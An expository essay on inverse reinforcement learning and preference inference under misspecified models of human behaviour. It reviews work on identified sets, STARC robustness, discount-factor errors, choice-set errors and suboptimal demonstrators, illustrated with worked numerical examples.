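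Some economists prefer to leave mistakes out of their models because mistakes are hard to observe and so become a free parameter that can fit anything. Köszegi and Rabin reply that it makes no sense to deal with this difficulty by assuming that mistakes don't exist, which is itself a strong assumption that choices can't test. The copying reward shows that tastes are a free parameter too, since a learner that allows enough of them can fit any behaviour without assuming any mistakes.

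### Using bets to find a false belief

A learner can do better if it can measure what Fiona believes, and Köszegi and Rabin show how to do this with bets. For a number r between 0 and 1, a bet on tails pays her a dollar with probability 1 − r if the coin lands tails, and a bet on heads pays her a dollar with probability r if it lands heads. We ask her for q, the highest r at which she would bet on tails, and then draw r at random. She gets the bet on tails if r is below q and the bet on heads otherwise.

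Suppose Fiona thinks tails has probability π. She then believes that betting on tails wins the dollar with probability π(1 − r) and betting on heads wins it with probability (1 − π)r. The first is larger exactly when r < π, so her best answer is q = π. She will answer 0.5 before any flips, 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails. The coin is fair, so the last two beliefs are false. With this information, a learner can use her beliefs in its model in place of the true odds and infer that she values money exactly as Giles does.

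The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, and that she prefers a higher chance of winning it. Her answers can't confirm the first assumption, because someone who knew the coin was fair but enjoyed being paid on tails after a run of heads would also answer 0.55. Köszegi and Rabin call the assumption "painfully reasonable", and it is reasonable for small bets on coins.

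It is much less reasonable when the person already has something at stake. For example, an investor may correctly think the stock market is as likely to fall as to rise, but have her savings in shares, so that an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her after a fall. She would bet on a fall whenever 2(1 − r) > r, that is, whenever r < 2/3. We would then wrongly infer that she thinks a fall is more likely than a rise.

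Bets might still help where mistakes do a lot of harm. Small investors trade so often that transaction costs take a substantial part of their returns. A learner that assumes exact maximisation would infer that they enjoy trading, and perhaps some of them do. Köszegi and Rabin suggest offering such investors bets on the shares they have just bought. If they bet that these shares will outperform others, they are probably trading because they misjudge the returns. But the data sets in which economists found the overtrading contain no such bets.

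People can also bet on their own behaviour. Each day we could let Alice choose between a cent if she works tomorrow and a cent if she waits. If she is naive, she bets on working every time and misses out on seven cents before the deadline. This method assumes that a cent is too small to change what she does and that she would rather have it on the option she ends up choosing. The method works less well when her behaviour varies for other reasons. Someone who exercises one evening in four may bet on exercise to give herself an incentive, knowing she will probably lose. Köszegi and Rabin say they have found no way to measure beliefs in such cases.

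Even a clearly false prediction may not determine the normative utility. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but who asks for anaesthetic during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her interests if she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, but her earlier choice is the better guide if it was a considered wish that she couldn't carry through. The failed prediction shows that she made a mistake, but we would need other evidence to tell which choice was the mistake.

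### Sets that shrink before they vanish

Often a learner has only the demonstrator's choices, so it must examine the set of utilities that fit them for signs that the true one has been ruled out. Econometricians face the same task when their assumptions and data narrow a parameter to a set of values, called the identified set. If an assumption is false, that set may be empty. It may also be very small, which is easy to mistake for a precise estimate.

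Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 6 euros to a customer. In one shop they buy it at 4 euros and refuse it at 8, so the learner puts its value between 4 and 8. A second shop displays the same wine among much more expensive bottles, where the customer acts as if it were worth b euros more. They buy it there at 4 + b and refuse it at 8 + b. The learner ignores the display and keeps only the values that fit both shops.

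| Effect of the display, b | Values that fit both shops | True value of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 8 | in the set |
| 1 | 5 to 8 | in the set |
| 3 | 7 to 8 | excluded |
| 3.9 | 7.90 to 8 | excluded |
| 5 | none | excluded |

The true value drops out of the set once b exceeds 2, but no contradiction appears until b exceeds 4 and the set becomes empty. Between these points, the set narrows as b grows. A learner that used the set's width to measure its uncertainty would therefore be most confident just before the contradiction appeared.

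Many confidence intervals for partially identified parameters consist of every value that a statistical test fails to reject. If the model is wrong and the test rejects nearly every value, a tiny interval remains. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2021) calls such results "spuriously precise". Testing the model first doesn't solve this. In the setting Stoye studies, with one lower and one upper bound, the best available test rejects the model only when the interval is empty, so a model that leaves a tiny interval passes.

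In *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, Andrews and Kwon study models defined by many inequalities and find that tests of the model have relatively low power against a range of errors. So a learner with a limited sample may well find no contradiction even when the true set is empty, and passing the test is weak evidence that the model is right.

When no utility satisfies every constraint, the usual response is to drop a constraint, and the result can depend heavily on which one. The learner could ignore Alice's last day and conclude that R ≤ 1, or ignore her waits and conclude that R ≥ 1.8. The second conclusion is correct, because present bias makes working look worse than it is, so if she works anyway, working must be worthwhile. But the learner can't tell from her choices alone that the mistakes were the eight waits rather than the work on the ninth day.

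*Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (Kédagni, Li and Mourifié, 2021) proves that this is a general danger. Researchers often check only some of a model's implications because checking all of them is too hard. This is cautious if the model is right, because the resulting set can only be too large. But if the model is wrong, two researchers can each find a set that looks fine but contradicts the other's.

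The wine example shows how this can happen. With b = 5, the first shop implies a value between 4 and 8, and the second a value between 9 and 13. Suppose a researcher checks only weighted averages of the two shops' bounds. Giving the second shop a weight of 90% yields 8.5 to 12.5, and giving it 10% yields 4.5 to 8.5, so only 8.5 passes both checks. A colleague who uses weights of 96% and 16% finds 8.8 instead. For bounds of this kind, Kédagni and colleagues prove that the weights can be chosen to produce any single value between the two conflicting bounds, here 8 and 9, so a larger gap between them allows a wider range of precise answers.

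The proposed remedy is to find every way of making the observations consistent by discarding as little of the data as possible, and to report all the values that any of these ways allows. For Alice this gives R ≤ 1 or R ≥ 1.8, and for the wine it gives 4 to 8 or 9 to 13. Each result includes the true value, so reporting both ranges is more honest than picking one, though the learner doesn't find out much. The remedy can also fail to recover the true value. Suppose three observations require a value between 0 and 10, a value of at most 2, and a value of at least 6. The first is consistent with each of the others, but those two conflict, so the method reports 0 to 2 or 6 to 10, which excludes the true value if it is 4.

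Other methods define a target that always exists. For the wine with b = 5, Stoye's interval would centre on 8.5, halfway between the conflicting bounds of 8 and 9, if we have estimated both equally well. With a standard error of 0.3 for each bound and independent errors, the 95% interval runs from about 8.1 to 8.9. This interval can't be empty or absurdly short, but its target is the midpoint between a sound bound and a biased one, and it excludes the wine's true value of 6. Stoye acknowledges that the practical relevance of this target may be unclear when the model is wrong.

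Kaido and Molinari avoid the problem of conflicting answers by using all of a model's implications at once. Their pseudo-true set doesn't depend on which of several equivalent lists of inequalities the researcher writes down. In one of their examples, two firms decide whether to enter a market. If the researcher misrecords a yes-or-no characteristic of the market, however rarely, the ordinary identified set is empty, but the pseudo-true set keeps roughly its original shape. We therefore can't judge the size of an error by whether the identified set is empty, since a trivial recording error can empty it and a serious bias like the shopper's can leave it nonempty.

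Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, calculate the probability that the model contradicts the data, meaning that its identified set is empty. They estimate how often people make each choice in each situation, draw many plausible versions of these frequencies, and work out the identified set for each one. The probability is the share of versions with an empty set. Under their conditions, as the data grow, this share approaches 1 if the set for the true frequencies is empty by a clear margin, and 0 if that set isn't empty.

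The method is useful for finding loud exclusion in noisy data, but it would not help the woman whose lunch app preselects the sandwich. Any frequency of soup orders strictly between 0 and 100% fits some difference in value between the soup and the sandwich, so no version of the frequencies leaves the set of compatible utilities empty. The probability of a contradiction stays at zero however many lunches the learner observes, and the learner goes on ranking the sandwich above the soup.

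## How far the inferred utility can be from the true one

The woman with the lunch app prefers soup, but the learner concludes that she prefers the sandwich. With only two options, this is the largest possible error in her ranking. By contrast, a learner that assumed the wrong noise level did no harm, because it only rescaled her utility. So some errors in the behavioural model matter far more than others. Since no model of a person will be perfect, we need to know whether a nearly correct model at least gives a nearly correct utility.

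### When a model is robust

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state the question precisely. As before, f is the learner's behavioural model and g is the process that really produces the behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The model f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

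1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. f can produce every behaviour that g can produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

Condition 1 is the main one. It requires any reward the learner settles on to lie within ε of the true reward. Condition 2 requires the same when the model is correct, so a model that leaves too much unidentified fails it. Condition 3 guarantees that some reward always fits, so the learner never gets an empty set, which would show that the model is wrong. Condition 4 only requires that the model contain some error.

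This definition is worst-case, so f fails if a single pair of rewards breaks condition 1, even if nobody is likely to have those rewards.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't reliably measure how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a large difference but leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. If one reward puts soup 0.001 above the sandwich and another puts it 0.001 below, the difference is tiny, but which meal is better depends on the reward used.

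Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, which compares two rewards in three steps. It first removes differences due to potential shaping and to redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average. Neither affects how a reward ranks policies. STARC removes them by replacing each reward with the one that has the lowest sum of squares among all rewards that differ from the original only in these ways. It then rescales each replacement to length 1, unless it is zero. Finally, it takes half the straight-line distance between the two resulting rewards.

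The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. A reward that is indifferent between all policies is 0.5 from any reward that isn't. If the two standardised rewards form an angle θ, their distance is sin(θ/2), so 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees. (Skalse and Abate describe rewards at 0.5 as nearly at right angles, but by their formula a right angle gives about 0.71.)

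The STARC distance compares how two utilities rank policies, including random ones, and ignores the overall strength of the preference. With two lunches, it can therefore only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The true gap of 1 and the inferred gap of −0.85 have opposite signs, so the distance between them is 1. When the app stopped preselecting the sandwich, the estimate rose to 0.06 and the distance fell to 0, even though the learner inferred that she hardly cared which lunch she got.

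With three options, the distance can take intermediate values. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, but the fitted model scores them at about 0.99, 1.10 and 0, a distance of 0.30 from the true utility. Someone who trusted these scores would pick B instead of A and lose half the difference in value between the best and worst answers.

The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards bounds such losses in general. Suppose we switch to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as the old one. The switch may still lose true reward, but the loss is at most a constant times the distance, measured as a share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies. Some such switch always loses at least a smaller constant times the distance, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

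### Errors that do no harm

Under the looser of the two standards of equivalence, the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that even by this standard, a model that assumes exact maximisation tolerates no misspecification. As before, their maximiser takes every optimal action with some probability. Suppose a person with reward R₂ behaves as an exact maximiser with reward R₁ would. The inferred reward R₁ meets the standard only if it has the same optimal policies as R₂. But then an exact maximiser with R₂ would behave just as the person does, so the model was not misspecified.

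The Boltzmann model does better, because it meets the same standard for any demonstrator who takes every action with nonzero probability and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. The demonstrator's noise can follow a different formula from the model's and can vary from one state to another.

The theorem doesn't apply to Xing's raters because condition 3 fails: no single set of scores fits all three comparisons. The case therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, even though most raters preferred the better answer in every pair and the model still got the ranking wrong.

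Under the stricter standard, which covers the ranking of all policies, the only error allowed in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β. The true β may depend on the person's reward, but it must be the same in every state. Similarly, the only error allowed in the maximum causal entropy model is a wrong amount of noise.

We can also allow a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate show that either noisy model is then ε-robust to g exactly when the person always behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. Villin and colleagues' slightly mistaken expert is similar, since that expert pursues a goal close to the true one. To apply this condition to a bias such as procrastination, we would first have to work out which reward the person appears to have and how far it is from their true one.

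### Small errors in the discount factor or the transition rule

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that a learner with nearly the right discount factor and transition rule can infer a reward that leads to very different policies. In their 2023 paper, they had expected the policies to be similar. Exact maximisation, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy all make predictions that don't change when we shape the reward. No model with this property is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong. The only exception is an environment where actions have no effect on what happens next.

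A tiny error in the assumed discount factor can have such an effect. Suppose a worker can start a job now, which we score as 0, or train for a year first. Training gives her u at once and v a year later, so it is worth u + γv to her, where γ is her discount factor. Her true values are u = 1 and v = 0, and her true γ is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.91.

Suppose she is Boltzmann-noisy and the learner knows her β. From how often she chooses training, it correctly infers that training is worth 1 to her, and it keeps every pair for which

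u + 0.91v = 1.

The true pair satisfies this, but so does u = −181 with v = 200. At her real discount factor, the second pair makes training worth −181 + 180 = −1. A learner that inferred this pair and advised her using her real discount factor would tell her not to train.

If the learner had assumed 0.90, every pair it kept would have made training worth 1, so it could have used any of them. The ambiguity is harmful only because the learner assumed the wrong discount factor. The two pairs above fit the data equally well, but at her real discount factor they are at distance 1 from each other. Any true reward must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them, which is where the 0.5 in the theorem comes from.

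The example needs two large rewards that almost cancel out. If the learner's error were 0.001 instead of 0.01, v would have to be about 2,000 to have the same effect. The theorem sets no limit on the size of rewards, so it applies to even the smallest error. If we knew v was between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 could change the value of training by at most 0.1, and the advice would still be right.

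An error in the transition rule can do the same damage if redistribution doesn't change the model's predictions, as is true of all three standard models. Skalse and Abate describe a walker on a slippery grid. A walker who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any step to the left. Another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left, so they lead to the same behaviour. On firm ground, where the walker always goes straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

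These two grids are very different, but the theorem also covers transition rules that differ only slightly and for a single action. It applies to false beliefs too, as with the woman who walked to the closed café. She planned with one transition rule, while the learner assumed she was using another.

Restricting the rewards the learner considers can help. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor can't change which policies are optimal, but Skalse and Abate point out that this is only because the discount factor no longer matters. A limit on the size of rewards would be more useful, but if the true reward exceeds that limit, the learner has ruled it out in advance.

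### Behaviour that is nearly right

Even if a person's behaviour is always close to what the model predicts, the inferred reward is sure to be close to the true one only if the model predicts clearly different behaviour for rewards that are far apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model does this, even if we allow the inferred reward to be any distance short of 1 from the true one. Their result covers both of the noisy models.

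In the lunch example with β = 1, someone who values soup 0.01 above the sandwich orders soup on 50.25% of days, and someone who values it 0.01 below orders soup on 49.75%. A bias that shifts her orders by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred ranking.

This is less worrying than it sounds because, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few people are likely to have. Their 2024 paper shows that requiring a minimum size for rewards isn't enough on its own. If soup is worth 100.01 and the sandwich 100, both rewards are large but the difference is still tiny. We need to assume a minimum size for the difference. If she preferred one lunch to the other by at least 1, she would order soup on at least 73% of days or at most 27%, and only a large bias could turn one into the other.

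### A bound that shrinks as the model improves

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, although they begin with a negative result. They describe a reward by numerical parameters and measure the error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters. For any finite record of continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, for every reward and in every state, yet the learner's error is more than half the largest possible.

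The demonstrator in this construction greatly overvalues the actions in the record, along with a tiny range around each, and otherwise behaves as the learner expects. In one example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and truly prefers low numbers, but greatly overvalues a minute interval around 1. If the record contains a single choice of 1, the learner infers that the person prefers high numbers. The interval can be so narrow that the person almost never picks from it, so the learner would be very unlikely to see this choice. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice.

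Their main result is a limit on the error. Let e be the distance between the true and inferred parameters, and D the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the learner's model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. Then the expected value of e² is at most

2D/c.

The bound rests on two assumptions. First, the true reward must be the only one that fits the data best under the demonstrator's real process. Second, the log-probability of every action must be strongly log-concave, which means that, as a function of the reward parameters, it curves downwards at a rate of at least c, both for the real demonstrator and in the learner's model. Roughly, if raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again.

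With unlimited data, the inferred reward is the one that maximises the average log-likelihood per choice. With the true reward, the learner's model predicts each choice worse than a perfect model would, by an average of D nats. The inferred reward cannot do better than a perfect model, so its advantage over the true reward is at most D. The log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least c, so moving a distance e from the inferred reward to the true one lowers it by at least ce²/2. Therefore ce²/2 ≤ D, which gives e ≤ √(2D/c).

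In the lunch example, D is 0.40. If the learner considers gaps between −2 and 2, the smallest curvature is about 0.105, so the error can be at most √(0.80/0.105) ≈ 2.8. The actual error is 1.85, which is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The bound guarantees the right ranking only if it is below 1, which requires D to be below about 0.05. For D to be that small, she would have to order soup on at least about 58% of days, instead of 30%.

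The learner can't calculate D, because D depends on the true reward. A gap of −0.85 fits her orders perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that D is small.

For certain biases, Hong and colleagues also limit D itself. If the person's discount factor differs from the one the learner assumes, D is at most

2AM/((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) × |γ − γ′|,

where A is the number of actions, M the largest reward, and γ and γ′ the two discount factors. This limit goes to zero as the two factors approach each other, but it can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500 nats.

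### Whether the two sets of results conflict

According to Skalse and Abate, a tiny error in the discount factor can reverse the inferred ranking. Hong and colleagues conclude that a tiny error can cause only a tiny error in the reward. The two results are consistent because Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's result depends on.

When the learner knew neither u nor v for the worker who chose to train, a whole line of pairs fitted her choices equally well, and some of them led to the wrong advice. The log-likelihood is flat along that line, so c is 0 and the bound places no limit on the error. Now suppose the learner knows that v is 10 and has to infer only u. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.91 instead of 0.90, it underestimates u by 0.1. Halving the error in the discount factor halves the error in u, as Hong and colleagues would expect.

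Skalse and Abate object that real problems rarely have a unique best-fitting reward, and they call strong log-concavity "rather opaque". Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple counterexample to strong log-concavity. On a small grid with an unknown reward between 0 and 10, going up is best when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so raising the reward makes that action less attractive and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and set it aside to study errors in the model.

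That is a reasonable way to study one problem at a time, but a learner usually faces both. The optimistic result applies best when we already know most of a person's reward and have only a few numbers left to infer, while the pessimistic result is more relevant when a learner must infer the whole reward from behaviour. We can reduce how much the learner must infer by assuming more about what people value, but a false assumption can also exclude the true utility.

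Even the optimistic result allows the exact true utility to be excluded. It shows only that the utility the learner settles on will be close to the true one if D is small enough. That is reassuring when the model is slightly wrong about someone, but it doesn't help with Alice, who waits on day 1 every time. An exact-maximisation model gives her behaviour a probability of zero at the true R, so D is infinite.

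### Experiments with simulated biases

Hong and colleagues tested their bound in small grid worlds. An agent tries to reach a goal worth 3 without falling into lava, and can stop earlier at a waypoint worth 1. In 30% of moves it goes in an unintended direction. The learner has to infer which of 64 values between 1 and 4 the goal has. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others gave too little weight to the future and stopped at the waypoint. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred value was small when D was small, and it rose less than proportionally as D grew.

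They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location from this play. Its estimates steadily improved as the researchers gradually replaced a near-perfect player in its model with an imitation of the real players.

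These results support the bound under the conditions it was designed for. In both games, the learner knew everything about the reward except one number, so little of the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe could arise.

An earlier study, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), compared many more biases. It used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried a reward, and each reward could take four values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. Each simulated demonstrator departed from rational planning in one of eight ways, including Boltzmann noise, optimism, loss aversion, an illusion of control over chance events and several forms of short-sightedness. The study tested each bias at many strengths and calculated the probability that the learner gave to the true reward after up to 30 steps of behaviour.

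The learner's score was its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's true reward, so lower scores are better. A learner that ignores the behaviour and gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores ln 64 ≈ 4.16. When the learner treated a biased demonstrator as merely Boltzmann-noisy, it could score worse than if it had kept its prior. In those cases, observing the person's behaviour lowered the probability it gave to their true reward.

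Log loss counts every reward except the true one as equally wrong, even one that would lead to the same decisions. But one of the paper's examples shows that the error can also affect decisions. On a small grid with a hole in the middle, a large reward is far away and a small one is nearby. A short-sighted person goes for the small reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the large one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

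For every departure from rationality except loss aversion, there was some strength at which a learner that knew the bias could learn more from the biased person than from a rational one. On the same grid, a rational person always goes for the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing, so their behaviour doesn't show what the small one is worth. The short-sighted person goes for the small reward only if it is worth something. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann-noisy behaviour reveals it completely.

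They found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where guessing scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and lower scores are better. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way whatever their preferred speed, and the learner scored 1.38. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner scored 0.69.

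The learner often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed Boltzmann noise. It also did better when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a short planning horizon when the demonstrator had a low discount factor. These results are consistent with the theorem about discount factors because the learner chose each of the three rewards from only four possible values, which didn't include any like −181 and 200.

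### When the learner is wrong about the options

A learner can also model a person's decision-making correctly but be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

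Similarly, if Alice waits on day 1 only because she is too ill to work, a learner that assumes she could have worked rules out R = 5.

To measure the effect, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a path across a grid with patches of lava. The person picks the best path from their own list, but the robot assumes they chose from a different list. The robot then infers how much the person minds lava and how much they mind taking longer. The researchers compared the policy the robot chose with the one it would have chosen if it had known the real list. They ignored cases where the person picked a path that wasn't on the robot's list, since the robot would notice those.

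They sorted the errors by how the two lists overlapped and whether the person's list included the best path, and ran 24 tests of each type. The median loss was zero for every type, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to what it did, but the average loss varied. When each list contained paths that the other lacked, and only the robot's list included the best path, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's list contained everything on the person's list plus the best path, the average was 0.23 and the largest was 1.6.

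The worst losses occurred when the person's choice was the worst path on the robot's list. Suppose both paths on the person's list are long and cross a lot of lava, and the person picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other path on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that the person wants to spend as long as possible in lava. In the other type of case, the robot's list also included the path the person rejected, which was even worse, and this limited the error.

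Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options. This works if the person had the best option and chose it, because adding worse options to the list then only strengthens the evidence for their true preferences. In these tests, adding them slightly improved the robot's performance on average. But it doesn't help in the peanut example, where the robot assumed an option that the person didn't have.

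## Widening the model of the demonstrator, and what it costs

When Alice waits for eight days and writes her paper on the ninth, a learner that assumes exact maximisation finds no value of R that fits. The obvious repair is to assume less about her. Instead of one behavioural model, the learner can consider a collection F of them, and keep a utility if at least one model in F leads from it to what she did:

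S(F) = all U for which f(U) equals the observed behaviour for some f in F.

Adding a model to F can bring the true utility back into the set, but it can't remove any utility that was already there, whereas more data can only shrink the set. So a learner that widens its model to avoid ruling out the true utility tends to find that utility harder to identify. Swapping a wrong model for the right one needn't make identification harder, but the learner would have to know which model is right.

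### Allowing a bounded loss

The simplest way to assume less is to let Alice make mistakes of any kind, as long as they don't reduce her utility too much. The learner would then keep every R under which her behaviour falls at most ε short of the best possible.

Her actions bring her R − 1.8. The best she could have done is R − 1 if R is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Her loss is therefore 0.8 if R is at least 1, and 1.8 − R otherwise.

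If ε is below 0.8, no R fits. At 0.8 the learner keeps every R of at least 1, the same set it would have inferred from a rational Alice who worked on day 1. At 1.3 it keeps every R of at least 0.5, and at 1.8 it can no longer rule out that the paper is worthless. The true value of 5 is in the set whenever ε is at least 0.8, so raising ε further only adds false values.

The learner can't infer ε from Alice's behaviour, because her loss depends on what she values. It needs another source for the limit, such as a teacher's judgement of how well she usually does.

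With several demonstrators, such limits can do more than make the true utility a possible answer again. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider a racing team that can watch professional drivers, test drivers and promising beginners. They assume that one demonstrator is optimal and that the learner knows a limit on how far each of the others falls short.

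Suppose three students have the same assignment as Alice, and the paper is worth 2 to each of them. Bea works on day 1, so the learner can infer that R ≥ 1. Carl never writes his paper. He gets 0 when he could have had R − 1, so if the learner knows that he loses at most 1, it can conclude that R ≤ 2. This rules out larger values, such as 50, that Bea's behaviour alone would allow.

In the general formula for the rationalisable set, the penalty D on actions the demonstrator never takes can be any size. Poiani and colleagues show that adding a less skilled demonstrator limits this penalty for actions that only the less skilled demonstrator takes. A second demonstrator who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no constraint, and neither does a limit so loose that no behaviour could exceed it.

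Kim and colleagues do without the optimal demonstrator. Suppose Bea is replaced by Dora, who works on day 2 and loses 0.1. If the learner sets Dora's limit at 0.1, it still concludes that R ≥ 1. Dora's and Carl's choices together therefore narrow R to between 1 and 2, although neither of them chose optimally.

Kim and colleagues prove two upper bounds on how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward that remains in such a set. The first bound uses how often the demonstrators and the optimal policy take each action in each state. The shortfall is at most the total difference between these frequencies plus the limit ε. The learner may use a blend of several demonstrators if that comes closer to the optimal policy. The bound holds because the demonstrators are within ε of the best under any remaining reward. No single reward exceeds 1 in this setting, so moving from the demonstrators'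 behaviour to the optimal policy can't lower the score by more than the difference in frequencies.

The second guarantee requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out. No demonstrator needs to be close to optimal. Many poor demonstrators can meet this requirement together if they are good at different things and their limits are tight.

In a simulation that illustrates this, twenty demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each knowing how to use only one. Under the reward the learner chose, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all twenty. With a maximum-entropy learner, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, since that learner mostly fitted the poor routes that the demonstrators had in common. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to score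 solutions to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the correct solution above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

Even complete success would leave the learner with every reward that fits an optimal demonstrator, including a constant reward. To choose among them, Kim and colleagues pick the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad.

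### When the limit is too strict

Both guarantees depend on none of the declared limits being too strict. In the simulation, each demonstrator was ignorant about different portals. A systematic bias that many people share is more dangerous, because it can make all of them fall short by more than the learner expects.

Suppose the learner thinks that nobody loses more than 0.5 by procrastinating. It now concludes from Carl's behavior that R ≤ 1.5, and from Carl's and Dora's together that R lies between 1 and 1.5. This range isn't empty, but it excludes the true value of 2. Adding twenty more students who behave like Carl, each with a limit of 0.5, doesn't change this range.

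Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the learned reward performs and whether the constraints still hold. For Carl and Dora, checking the constraints does not reveal the error. The learner can tighten Carl's limit from 1 to 0 without a contradiction, leaving R = 1 as the only possible value, even though any limit below 1 rules out the true value.

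Lazzati and colleagues allow a lower limit on the loss as well as an upper one. This can narrow the set, but it adds another assumption that can be wrong. If the learner believes that Alice lost between 0.9 and 1.8, it infers from her full record that R is between 0 and 0.9. If R were above 0.9 but no more than 1, she would have lost less than 0.9, and if R were above 1, she would have lost exactly 0.8.

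They also propose replacing the yes-or-no test with a degree of compatibility, measured by how much the demonstrator would lose under each reward, so that no reward is ruled out completely. This helps with computation in large problems, which is their main purpose, but it can't correct a bias. Carl would lose nothing if the paper were worth 1 or less to him, but he loses 1 under its true value of 2, so ranking rewards by compatibility puts those false values first.

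### Modelling the bias

A limit on the size of mistakes ignores their direction. A learner that knows how Alice goes wrong can do better.

Suppose the learner knows that Alice is naive about her present bias and gives everything later half weight. It can then explain why she waited for eight days, and it learns nothing about R from the waiting. From her work on day 9 it infers that R ≥ 2.8, as we found earlier. This bound is correct, and it is tighter than the R ≥ 1 it would have inferred from a rational Alice working on day 1.

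If the learner doesn't know her weight b, it has to infer b and R together. She waits on the first eight days only if b is below 10/11, and works on the ninth only if −1 + b(R − 0.8) ≥ 0, that is, if

R ≥ 0.8 + 1/b.

Every R above 1.9 satisfies both conditions for some b. At R = 2, b must be between 0.83 and 0.91, while at R = 5 it can be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.91. The learner no longer rules out the true value, but its estimate of R is less precise.

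In this case, further experiments can restore the precision too. When the experimenter varied the cost of working on day 1, the exact-maximisation learner mistook Alice's switching point, 0.1, for the value of her paper. A learner that allows for present bias can instead use that number to find b, because the switch happens at 0.1b/(1 − b), which gives b = 0.5. If the experimenter also varies the cost on day 9, Alice works whenever it is at most 0.5(5 − 0.8) = 2.1. The learner already knows b, so it can use this second switching point to find R = 0.8 + 2.1/0.5 = 5.

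So widening the model doesn't always leave the learner with permanent ambiguity. It worked here because the learner had only one unknown bias to measure, had the right formula for it, and could vary the cost on different days.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. The demonstrators look for somewhere to eat in a small town. They may discount the future, and those who do may be naive or sophisticated about it. They may have false beliefs about which places are open, and they choose with some random error.

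One walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut store on the way and eats donuts instead. If we assume the walker knows what is open, either this is a large random error or the walker is a naive discounter. In the second case, this single lapse limits the difference in value from both sides. The café must be worth more than the donuts, or the walker wouldn't have set off for it, but it can't be worth much more, or the walker would have resisted the donuts.

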